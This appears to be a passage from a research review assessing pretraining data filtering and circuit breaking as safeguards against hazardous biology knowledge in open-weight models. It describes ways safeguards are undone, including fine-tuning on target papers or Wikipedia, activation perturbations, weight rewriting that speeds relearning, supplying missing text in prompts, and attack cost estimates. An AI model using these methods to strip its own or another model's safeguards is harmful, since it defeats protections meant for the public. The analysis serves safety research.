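Filtering slightly lowered performance in the retained domain, by 1.7 points on MMLU with the strong filter and 0.1 with the weak one. The weakly filtered model's higher average score probably doesn't reflect greater ability. Nearly all of the increase comes from LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47 to 54 per cent. LAMBADA scores also rose by eight to ten points when the researchers fine-tuned their models on exam questions, so performance on this test seems to shift easily for reasons unrelated to the filter.

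O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology knowledge with the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. This is a reasonable way to separate the two domains, but it means that the biology score does not measure how much filtering might worsen a model's answers to a virologist's legitimate questions.

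To compare with filtering, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, because Che and colleagues had found it among the hardest methods to undo. They also tried combining it with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to bring out unwanted behaviour and trains the model to suppress it. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking were about equally effective. Circuit breaking did better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering on the completion-style ones, and both had similarly small effects on general ability.

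The same was true when the researchers attacked through the prompt. Filtering held up better on average against an opening passage optimised to draw out correct answers, but circuit breaking held up better when the prompt began with sixteen solved examples. Someone who could test the models only through prompts would have had little reason to prefer either method.

### Fine-tuning on the target domain

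In the main tampering test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on Li and colleagues' collection of target-domain papers, going through it twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This was almost ideal material for an attacker, because the collection includes the papers from which the WMDP-Bio questions came. The researchers made four runs. Two updated all the weights, and two used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and needs fewer computing resources.

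All the models' scores rose. O'Brien and colleagues report that the model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training. The filtered models were still noticeably below it at the end of the run.

"Deep Ignorance" describes this as more than ten times the resistance of existing post-training methods. It lists the longest fine-tuning attack in each of ten earlier studies of hazardous biology. None went beyond 3,000 steps, and four stopped at 20 or fewer. However, those figures only record how long the attacks ran, and some safeguards had failed well before the end. The direct comparison with circuit breaking supports the claim better, because both methods were attacked with the same data for the same number of steps.

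### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

The researchers then repeated the attack with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking again quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

This result is more informative about the two kinds of ignorance than the main test. General encyclopaedia articles are unlikely to teach specialised virology, so the model with circuit breaking must have had the knowledge all along, like the models that Łucki and colleagues tested. The filtered models showed no sign of hidden knowledge. Their unchanged scores would be weak evidence on their own, because some other unrelated text might have brought the answers out, but the training record gives an independent reason to think that the knowledge was never there.

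Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents for purposes unrelated to biology. This could remove the safeguard from a model protected by circuit breaking without the company noticing. A filtered model would regain the knowledge only if someone set out to restore it and found text that contains it.

For the conference version, O'Brien and colleagues added a test with a third kind of text. They fine-tuned the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model on the 80,000 documents in the annealing mix that their classifier had rated most likely to be hazardous. After about 150 million tokens, this raised WMDP-Bio scores less than the same amount of training on the papers did, and the gap was especially large on the completion-style questions.

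The researchers take this as a sign that their main attack was demanding, and it probably was. It also suggests that text an automatic filter picks out is a poor substitute for a collection experts have chosen. But the WMDP-Bio questions came from the papers, so the comparison may show only that the papers were close to the exam. The 80,000 documents could have taught the models a good deal of biology that the exam does not cover. The researchers add that an attacker with all the removed text, instead of only the highest-scoring part, would probably narrow the gap.

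### Where filtering did worse, and what the researchers added to it

Filtering did worse in one of the tampering tests. The researchers altered the models' activations directly, with a disturbance they had optimised on 32 questions, and the filtered models then did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version of the exam. The same attack failed on the completion-style version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance improved the models' general skill at picking out plausible options, which fits both results, but they did not test this separately.

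Filtering also gave little protection when the prompt contained the missing passage. The researchers doubt it would prevent habits such as toxic language, which do not depend on precise facts.

Since filtering and circuit breaking fail against different attacks, O'Brien and colleagues combined them. The filtered models with circuit breaking resisted both the solved examples in the prompt and the disturbed activations better than models with filtering alone, and did about as well on the other tests. Any improvement against fine-tuning was slight, as expected, because a little fine-tuning disables circuit breaking and leaves only the protection from filtering. The combination is therefore most useful to a developer who keeps the weights private, since anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can remove the circuit breaking.

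Another addition, training on false information, also failed. The researchers reasoned that false beliefs in a model might slow an attacker down more than ignorance does. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target-domain papers in two ways and mixed the results into the annealing text of strongly filtered models. The first version contained errors that a layperson would not notice. The second replaced the dangerous content with basic cell biology, often absurdly. The sample passage in the instructions describes the anthrax bacterium as a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus".

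Models that had read the false documents seemed slightly slower to relearn on the multiple-choice questions. Otherwise the documents did not help, and they often raised WMDP-Bio scores. The researchers suggest that the documents may not have taught any consistent false belief, because each had its own errors. They also suggest that the text may have made the models more familiar with the vocabulary of biology, which helped them guess. If false documents can raise WMDP-Bio scores, familiarity may also explain part of the rise after fine-tuning on real papers, so some of the recovery in the main test could be less dangerous than it appears.

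### What "resistant" means, and what an attack costs

O'Brien and colleagues count a model as tamper-resistant if its WMDP-Bio score stays below the unfiltered model's after the attack. They distinguish this from being tamper-robust, and say they do not expect filtering to withstand attacks that use unlimited good data. They hope it will be enough against people who have little data.

In a University of Oxford press release, co-author Stephen Casper went further, saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiments do not support this. The filtered models' scores rose during the attack, which used only 305 million tokens, less than 0.06 per cent of the number used to train the models.

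Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard with such an attack would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that their four runs took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors. From this, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run that updates all the weights would need close to ten processor-hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour. The computing speed that O'Brien and colleagues measured during pretraining gives a similar estimate of roughly nine hours on a single processor.

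The $50 price for the run is sound, but it would pay for only a partial recovery, so "reversing" is too strong a word. After the full 10,000 steps, the filtered models were still below the unfiltered one. The experiment doesn't show what a full recovery would cost. It might not be much more, since a run ten times as long would cost only about $500, provided the attacker had enough suitable text for it.

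O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that computing power is a weak barrier. Anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps, they write, can almost certainly continue for a few thousand more at very little cost. They see data as the real obstacle. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on WMDP, which is a fairly harmless stand-in. Collecting good training text on a real weapon could take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help, and the shortage of experts might make it harder still. Maiwald and colleagues partly agree. Their cost estimate depends on having a suitable dataset, which they say may not always be available, and they add that some actors cannot yet fine-tune a language model at all.

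The $200,000 is a poor guide to an attacker's costs, however. It covers exam questions that experts wrote for several fields, which an attacker would not need. The biology papers that weakened the effect of filtering in this experiment were published articles. One capable group could also share its dataset or finished model, and the next person would pay almost nothing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the effort of building such a dataset and the success of training on it is not well understood.

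So the dispute is more about who can obtain the right text than about the price of computing. Choosing thousands of relevant papers may be a serious obstacle for someone who knows little biology and works alone. It would hardly slow a trained microbiologist, though a microbiologist would also gain less from the model. Filtering still has a clear advantage over circuit breaking here, because an attacker can undo circuit breaking with Wikipedia articles.

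The study's lead author has since become more pessimistic. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) writes that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and worries that the paper painted a "too rosy" picture. The early version of the paper argued in a footnote that a model with a search tool would give an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could use the same tool directly. O'Brien now considers this a mistake that came from thinking of models as the chatbots of summer 2025. Although he could write code himself, by autumn 2026 he gained a great deal from a group of AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock. An attacker might likewise gain from a capable model that starts out ignorant of the subject. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then to fail as models improve.

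None of this changes the measurements, but slowing an attacker down matters less in practice if the attacker can hand the slow work to other models. *DETER (2026)* reports that actively suppressing a subject during pretraining makes relearning take substantially more fine-tuning than filtering does, which suggests that developers may at least be able to slow attackers further.

### Small models and a proxy exam

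The study's models are all small, text-only base models. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on the original WMDP-Bio. The unfiltered model reached 53 per cent, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a public model of similar size, scored 72 and the smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 61.

This leaves little room to measure recovery, because the unfiltered model scores only 11 points above guessing on the completion-style questions. A better-trained model would have more knowledge to lose, which would make it easier to see how much fine-tuning restores. It might also relearn the subject from less text, or infer some of the missing facts from the biology it still knows. The study tested only one size of model, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

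WMDP-Bio also limits the result because it tests only recall. A low score is better evidence that a model lacks particular facts than that it couldn't help someone who already knows most of them.

O'Brien and colleagues also took the filter's keywords from the same collection of papers that supplied the exam questions and the text for the main attack. This helped the filter remove the kind of text that the exam was about, and it helped the attacker by providing that kind of text for fine-tuning. A developer who wanted to exclude a real hazard would probably have no such collection and would have to guess which text matters, as would the attacker. The experiment does not show which of them this would hinder more.

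The researchers tuned their attacks as well as they could, but they point out that the failure of one attack doesn't show that others would fail. They released the models, so other people can try stronger attacks. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models (2026)* reports that one mathematical change to the strongly filtered model's weights before fine-tuning raised its final accuracy by 8.7 percentage points.

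## Does absent information guarantee slow recovery?

The change that added those 8.7 points taught the filtered model no biology, and before fine-tuning the model gave the same answers with or without it. The argument from exclusion depends on the assumption that an attacker needs a lot of training to supply information a model never had. Domenic Rosati, Alessa Carbo and colleagues made the change to test that assumption. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), they prove that the absence of information alone cannot guarantee that an attacker will need a lot of training. The proof also applies to unlearning, since an ideal unlearning method would remove information too.

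### Mutual information, recovery time and certificates

Mutual information measures how much one uncertain quantity reveals about another. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and writes the result on a card. For anyone who hasn't seen the card, the two results are equally likely, and that uncertainty amounts to one bit. Reading the card removes it, so the coin and the card share one bit of information. A card with only the date on it would leave the uncertainty as it was, and the mutual information would be zero. In symbols,

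I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows Z.

For data exclusion, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues take the mutual information between a set of harmful documents and the trained weights. Complete filtering brings it to zero, because the weights come out the same whichever harmful documents the developer removed. For unlearning, they take the mutual information between the correct answers and the model's internal representation of the questions. If that is zero, no method can recover the answers from the representation.

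In the filtering case, zero means only that the weights do not depend on the particular documents the developer excluded. Other text may have taught the model much of the same subject. For example, a model trained without a certain set of bread recipes may still know a good deal about yeast and ovens.

Recovery time is the number of fine-tuning updates an attacker needs before the model's error on the attack data falls to a chosen level:

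τ = the smallest t for which L(θₜ) ≤ ε

Here θₜ is the weights after t updates, L is the average loss on the attack data, and ε is the chosen level. The answer depends on the attack, including which weights the attacker trains and how large each step is.

A certificate guarantees a minimum recovery time. It has to hold for the fastest attack it covers, just as a safe with a 30-minute burglary rating has to resist every tool the rating covers for 30 minutes. Any model that starts above the chosen error level needs at least one update, so a certificate of one update is useless. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues ask whether mutual information alone is enough to calculate a useful certificate.

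### One function, many sets of weights

The argument starts from the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. For example, a toy model with two weights, a and b, might output a × b × x. It outputs zero for every x when a = 1 and b = 0, and also when a = 10 and b = 0. Multiplying a by ten and dividing b by ten turns the first version into the second, and this step is reversible. A reversible change neither adds nor destroys information, so the mutual information is the same for both versions.

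However, the two versions learn at different speeds. Suppose an attacker wants the output to be 1 when x is 1, and trains on squared error with a step size of 0.01. The first update changes b by the step size times a. In the version with a = 1, b moves to 0.01 and the output becomes 0.01. The output takes about 60 updates to reach 0.5. In the version with a = 10, b moves to 0.1, so the output is 10 × 0.1 = 1 after a single update.

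A certificate based only on mutual information would have to give both versions the same number, and the number would have to be true of the faster one. So, for any model,

certificate ≤ the recovery time of the fastest equivalent version

In this toy case, the attacker could make the slow version learn just as fast by choosing a larger step size. In a large model, one step size usually applies to billions of weights. Making some weights larger and others smaller changes how fast they learn relative to one another, and adjusting a single step size cannot reproduce that effect.

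A developer might try to use the same freedom defensively by releasing a version that learns slowly. In an earlier paper, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, the same group (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) built a method that makes ordinary fine-tuning break down while leaving a model's answers nearly unchanged. They also proved that an attacker who understands the method can restore fast learning, using resources that grow only in proportion to the model's size.

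### A trace that still reveals the label

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues then show that a model can keep all the harmful information and still recover slowly, depending on the order of its training examples. Their example is a model with one parameter, θ, which starts at zero and is also the model's output. One harmful example has a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every safe example has the label 0. Each update moves θ a fixed fraction of the way towards the current example's label.

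Suppose the fraction is one half. The harmful example moves θ from 0 to +0.5 or −0.5, and every safe example after it halves θ. After ten safe examples, θ is about +0.0005 or −0.0005. The output is so small that the model appears to have almost forgotten the harmful example, but the weights still contain the full bit because the sign of θ gives the label with certainty.

Now let an attacker fine-tune the model on the harmful example, moving θ a tenth of the way to the label at each update, until it is within 0.1 of the label. The paper's formula gives these recovery times:

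| Training | θ at release | Information about the label | Updates to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten safe examples, then the harmful one | ±0.5 | 1 bit | 16 |
| The harmful example, then ten safe ones | ±0.0005 | 1 bit | 22 |
| Safe examples only | 0 | 0 bits | 22 |

The model trained on the harmful example at the start takes as long to recover as the model never trained on it, although only the former contains the label. Moving the example to the end of training shortens recovery without adding information, because θ then starts recovery closer to its target.

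The example depends on perfect arithmetic, but real models store their weights with limited precision, so enough safe training would eventually round the trace away. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also tested the idea on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They kept the amount of training on a target task fixed and varied when it came amid other training text. Recovery tended to be faster when the target training came later, though they did not measure the information in the weights in that experiment.

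This complicates tests that compare relearning speeds, such as Lee and colleagues' experiments with Korean. If a model relearns quickly from data that cannot teach the answer, that is still good evidence that it already had the knowledge. Slow relearning is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the model may retain a trace too faint to help the attacker's training much.

### No information, and recovery in one update

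The argument about equivalent versions limits what a certificate can guarantee, but does not show that the limit is low. A certificate could still be useful if every version of a model without the information learned slowly. The researchers ruled this out by constructing a model that has no information about the answer and recovers in one update.

The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is always the same as the input. The model outputs a × X, and its developer releases it with a = 0. It then outputs zero whatever the input, so its output carries no information about the answer. An attacker who fine-tunes it faces the loss

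L(a) = ½(a − 1)²

since X² is always 1. At a = 0 the slope is −1, so one update with a step size of 1 moves a to exactly 1, and every answer is correct.

Suppose the developer of the same model filters out all harmful data, leaving a at zero and training the rest of the model on safe data alone. The weights are then also independent of the harmful data, so both kinds of mutual information are zero, but recovery still takes one update. Mutual information alone therefore can't certify that recovery will take more than one update.

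Recovery is so quick because the input already contains what the task needs, so the model only has to learn to pass it on. Building a real weapon is nothing like this task, and nobody would expect a language model to learn virology in one update. But a filtered model keeps a lot of general biology, and the proof shows that the amount of information the developer removed doesn't measure how much the remaining knowledge would help an attacker.

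A model with zero information about a capability may recover it in one update or not at all. In the two-weight model with a = 0 and b = 0, the slope is zero in every direction, so ordinary fine-tuning never moves either weight, though an attacker could still change one by hand. With a = 0 and b = 1, the output is the same, but one update of step size 1 is enough for recovery.

The researchers also built intermediate cases by adding a small trainable part to Pythia-160M for sorting news articles by topic. They made fourteen versions, all of which gave identical outputs and carried no information about the topics. At the same step size, the fastest version typically reached 70 per cent accuracy after one update, another needed about 306, and several had not reached it after 500. In all but one version, a suitably larger step size would have exactly restored the fastest version's progress, so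 most of the slow versions would have delayed only an attacker who didn't adjust the step size.

In another experiment, the researchers trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model from Google, to classify news by topic, then made it unlearn two of the four topics. The unlearned model needed 252 updates on average to recover them, while a pretrained model that had never been trained on the news task needed only 75. This comparison is a poor test of data exclusion, though, because the second model had not learned the two retained topics either, and its pretraining may have included news. Pretraining clearly mattered, since a network with random starting weights had not learned the task after 1,000 updates. Rewriting the weights of one unlearned model, without changing its outputs, reduced its recovery time from 280 updates to 25.

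To get a real certificate, someone would have to limit how much progress an attacker can make at every point in the fine-tuning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction. If a model's outputs respond strongly enough to changes in its weights throughout the attack, then

excess loss after t updates ≤ (1 − r)ᵗ × excess loss at the start

where excess loss is the amount above the lowest loss the model can reach, and r depends on the step size and on how strongly the outputs respond. With r = 0.01, 230 updates are enough to cut the excess loss to a tenth. That tells a developer that the attacker will need at most 230 updates, whereas a certificate has to state how many the attacker will need at least.

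### The Deep Ignorance models again

The proof leaves open how much filtering slows recovery in practice. To study this, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used the unfiltered and strongly filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. They rewrote each model's weights in an equivalent form, which sped up learning in the filtered model and slowed it in the unfiltered one. The rewriting took a single pass over part of the weights and required no data or training.

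They then fine-tuned both models, in their original and rewritten forms, on 1,172 questions from WMDP-Bio itself. Each run lasted 293 updates and used every question once. They held back another 100 questions for testing, and trained each version three times, with the training questions in a different order each time.

| Model | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-out questions |
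|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, original | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, sped up | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

In their original forms, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one and finished about ten points behind on the training questions. Speeding up the filtered model closed that gap. Slowing the unfiltered model made it take longer to reach 60 per cent than the original filtered model did.

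In their introduction, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured was an artefact of how the weights happened to be written. They write that, after accounting for this, filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect". This conclusion goes well beyond the proof, and the experiment supports it only weakly.

The near-tie between 69.3 and 68.9 per cent is on questions from the training set. An inability claim depends more on whether the model can answer questions it did not train on, and on those the sped-up filtered model was still six points behind. The rewriting closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap. Neither figure is precise, because all three runs used the same 100 test questions. With so few, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about five points, so the remaining gap could be several points larger or close to zero.

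The comparison is also lopsided because the researchers sped up only the filtered model. By their own reasoning, a fair test would compare the fastest version of each model. If the same rewriting also helps the unfiltered model, the gap would open again, but they did not test this in any of their four conditions.

Slowing the unfiltered model provides only limited evidence. An attacker has no reason to use the slow form, and someone who received a model in that form could try to rewrite it or change the step size. The slowed model also ended at 42.7 per cent on the held-out questions, while O'Brien and colleagues measured 52.8 per cent on the whole exam before any attack. The two figures come from different sets of questions, but the ten-point drop suggests that fine-tuning damaged the model's performance rather than slowly improving it. The result is still a useful warning that a model trained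 on all of the hazardous text can show a slow recovery curve.

The attack also differed greatly from the original one. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for up to 34 times as many updates, while Rosati, Carbo and colleagues trained on exam questions, which could teach a model the exam's quirks along with some biology. The sped-up filtered model scored 54.0 per cent, which is within the range that other language models reached when they saw only the answer options. Practice on other multiple-choice exams had barely helped a filtered model, but those exams would not have had the same quirks. Testing the model on the completion-style questions would help settle how much of the recovery came from knowledge of biology.

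Finally, they used the plainest form of gradient descent, for which their mathematics holds exactly. They note that other optimisers, the rules that turn errors into weight changes, need separate analysis. Many attackers would use an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, and the rewriting might help them more or less than it did here.

The group's earlier paper is further evidence that the attacker's settings strongly affect the result. At the highest step size tested there, the strongly filtered model passed 60 per cent on WMDP-Bio after about 126 updates, but at a lower step size it still had not passed that score after 510. Llama 3.1 8B models with various post-training safeguards needed only about 20 to 66 updates at the highest step size. Filtering still took the longest to undo, but by much less than the tenfold margin in *Deep Ignorance*. This comparison is also rough,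 because the two kinds of safeguard were applied to different base models.

### What remains of the case for filtering

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues are more careful later in their paper, where they limit the conclusion about the *Deep Ignorance* models to "these runs and budget" and describe the overall result as a limit on certification, not on the usefulness of filtering or unlearning. That reading fits their evidence. A developer can no longer infer from the training record alone that recovery will take some minimum number of updates. The developer has to measure recovery, and should include attackers who first rewrite the weights.

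In their reanalysis, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues appear to have found a faster attack than O'Brien and colleagues did. But the reanalysis did not include the earlier fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking but not filtering. The faster attack used text about the target domain, so it provides little evidence about whether a filtered model could recover the capability by accident.

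O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026. Other researchers continue to rank filtering above post-training safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues, also writing in October, call strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several *Deep Ignorance* authors worked, took a similar but more guarded view on 26 October. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most promising safeguards because it "often" takes significantly more computation to undo. Both judgements rest on measurements of how difficult recovery is. The proof does not contradict those measurements, but they do not establish how the difficulty would change if the attacker rewrote the weights first.

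## Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt or by search

Putting the missing text in a model's prompt requires only a copy of the text and works even on closed models, whereas fine-tuning the model or rewriting its weights requires some access to those weights. The user can supply the text, or a model with a search tool can find it. A model might also need no document if it can infer the missing facts from those the developer let it learn.

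### The open-book experiment

O'Brien and colleagues built 1,000 questions from paper abstracts to test the simplest case, in which the user already has the right document. They instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write questions with a single correct answer that experts would know without the abstract, and that non-experts would find hard without it but trivial with it.

Models trained on filtered data did about as well as the unfiltered model once they had the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did badly even with the answer in the prompt, whether or not their training data was filtered. Circuit breaking disrupts the activations that hazardous text produces, seemingly whether the text is in the question or in an attached abstract. This would probably hinder legitimate work too, since a virologist who asked such a model about a published paper would be giving it the kind of task it failed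 in the test.

No model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the open-book test, presumably because the fine-tuning disabled circuit breaking and left a filtered model that could use the information in the prompt.

The open-book test is much easier than real research. The researchers had picked the right abstract for each question, and they wanted questions that the abstract would make trivial. A high score shows that a model can find a stated fact in a short passage, but not that it could find twenty relevant papers, notice where they disagree and plan an experiment from them.

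### Forgotten and never learned

A year before *Deep Ignorance*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had argued that unlearning cannot stop a model from using knowledge it gets from the prompt. The argument depends on in-context learning, which is a model's ability to do a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. In simplified notation, they expect that for a question x about the forbidden subject, someone can find an added text p such that

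M(x) ≈ M′(p + x)

where M is the original model and M′ is the model after unlearning. With the right text in its prompt, the unlearned model answers about as well as the original did.

They illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer then completely removes the concept of a tiger. The model still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes, so a user can restore the missing one by writing that a tiger is a big striped cat. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the concept of stripes as well, and then the model could no longer recognise a zebra.

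The same reasoning applies to data exclusion. Exact unlearning, the strictest standard, requires the result to be indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data, so perfect unlearning gives the developer a model that never learned the subject. If a user can teach that model about tigers in one sentence, neither better unlearning nor filtering will prevent it. Shumailov and colleagues therefore define "ununlearning" to include knowledge that a model never learned.

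Their paper argues this with examples and reports no experiments. The tiger example is also unusually favourable to the user, because the model lacks only one concept and knows everything needed to understand it. If the model lacked that background too, the prompt would have to supply far more information.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested a case like this by training language models only on English text from before 1931, so the models should have known nothing about digital computers. They then showed the models a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was correct.

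The models did far worse than otherwise identical ones trained on the modern web, although they improved slowly with scale. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Poor scans of old books may account for part of the gap. The researchers found that, with the same amount of computation, training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave 30 per cent of the performance of training on human ones.

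A developer who filters hazardous biology is in a much weaker position than this, because the model still knows general biology and a document only has to supply the hazardous part. Excluding neighbouring subjects too would make the document harder for the model to use, but it would also deprive students, doctors and other users of that knowledge.

### Working out what the developer withheld

A model may also infer a missing fact from related text that passed the filter. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this can happen during training. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance between "City 50337" and known cities, such as 16,900 kilometres to Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the statements named it. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris, and the researchers added random errors to the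 distances.

In principle, three exact distances are usually enough to fix a point on the globe. The fine-tuning data gave about 5,000 inexact distances for each of five hidden cities. The researchers then asked which country one of them, City 50337, was in, what it was called and what people ate there. The prompts contained no distances, and the model answered without writing out any reasoning. Across ten fine-tuned models, the correct answers were consistently more probable than they would have been if the models had not linked each label to its city.

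The fine-tuned models also learned how biased a coin was from individual flips, and could define some mathematical functions after seeing only inputs and outputs. They failed on other functions, and Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that tested both, so stronger models may be able to infer more.

This experiment is only a loose analogy for filtering out a hazard. GPT-3.5 had already been trained on a great deal of information about Paris and only had to work out which city the label stood for. A closer test would remove Paris from the training data altogether and then ask the model to describe it. The thousands of statements about each city were also far more concentrated than the hints a filter would probably leave behind.

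Most of the follow-up work studies different inferences. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines how models use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that, after fine-tuning on insecure code, could state that its code was insecure. Another model learned nineteenth-century bird names and then behaved as if it lived in that century. Both models generalised from narrow training, but neither reconstructed a withheld scientific result.

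*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) comes closer, with tests in materials science and genomics whose answers postdate the models' training data. Only an exact match counts. Unpublished results and filtered ones are missing from the training data for different reasons, but a model has to do the same work to find either. The researchers trained models on datasets with different shares of "monofacts", facts that appear only once, and identified this share as a key influence on how much the models discover. If the same is true of hazardous biology, the risk from inference depends on both the kind and the amount of related text that a filter leaves in.

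A model that seems to have inferred excluded knowledge may instead have learned it from text the filter missed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an early language model that produced basic French when prompted, although its training data had apparently contained none. The paper also notes that unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents. A few French phrases in English web pages could explain the result.

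Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can also combine facts when asked a question. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) warns that knowledge that seems gone when a question is asked one way may be recoverable through correlated facts or a chain of inferences. However, the paper studies unlearned models, which may still hold the missing fact in their weights.

None of these researchers asked a strong reasoning model that had never been trained on a hazardous subject to derive the excluded facts. People discovered each of those facts, so discovery is possible, but in biology it usually took experiments as well as reasoning. A model that can only reason from permitted text would have a harder task than one whose user can run experiments and report the results.

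### Whether the model adds anything to the search

O'Brien has disowned the *Deep Ignorance* footnote that played down search tools, and Anthropic counts tool use as an objection to filtering. The footnote's reasoning, that people can search for themselves, fits the open-book test, where a non-expert who has the abstract should find the question trivial and hardly need a model. Most research papers are harder to use because they are written for specialists. A novice may not know which papers matter or how to combine a method from one with a result from another, and may not find an explanation in any of them when an experiment fails.

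*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with only ordinary internet access to novices who could also use several leading models from 2025. One of the models, Gemini Deep Research, searches the web and writes detailed reports. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest.

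After statistical adjustment, novices with models answered about 17 per cent of the problems correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for those without. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models. On a test of practical virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7 per cent with models and 5.1 per cent without, while experts with internet access but no models scored 22.2 per cent. Both groups of novices could open the same public web pages, so access to documents alone cannot explain the difference.

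In one of the eight sets, a long virology design problem, the researchers gave the novices the key paper. Access to models made no clear difference on this set. Novices with models averaged 53.4 per cent, and those without averaged 58.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, with the paper supplied, the novices had to read the literature rather than search for it. If so, a person who already has the right document gains much less from a model. But this is only one task, the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions, and some models refused to help with it.

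Language models rated the participants' written answers without knowing which group had written them. By these ratings, access to models raised the rate at which participants corrected major errors by 37 percentage points, though the estimate is very uncertain, with a range from about 6 to 67 points. The researchers think this error correction may explain the improvement better than extra information does.

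Laboratory work gave a less dramatic result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of summer 2025. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that simulate the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models and five of the 76 without them completed the core tasks.

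The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

One explanation is that novices lack hands-on skill, which no text can supply. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also a cause. They reread the transcripts and notebooks for a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. In the trial, 56 participants with access to models had been counted as requesting the correct pieces, but many had requested wrong ones too. Only 29 used the right pieces and the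 right method in their final attempt, and 12 of the 56 succeeded overall.

Rodriguez and colleagues therefore put the success rate of the hands-on step as high as 41 per cent (12 out of 29), compared with the 21 per cent implied by the original count. The higher rate may be too high for novices in general, since the people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work. But a model could have chosen the pieces from the sequences alone. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger benefit.

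Troubleshooting is also the task a document helps with least. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) notes that laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Its benchmark gives AI agents 100 routine tasks that require interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol, though the models still fall short in some areas. A published protocol describes how an experiment should go, but a model that can read a photograph of the user's failed experiment may be able to suggest what went wrong.

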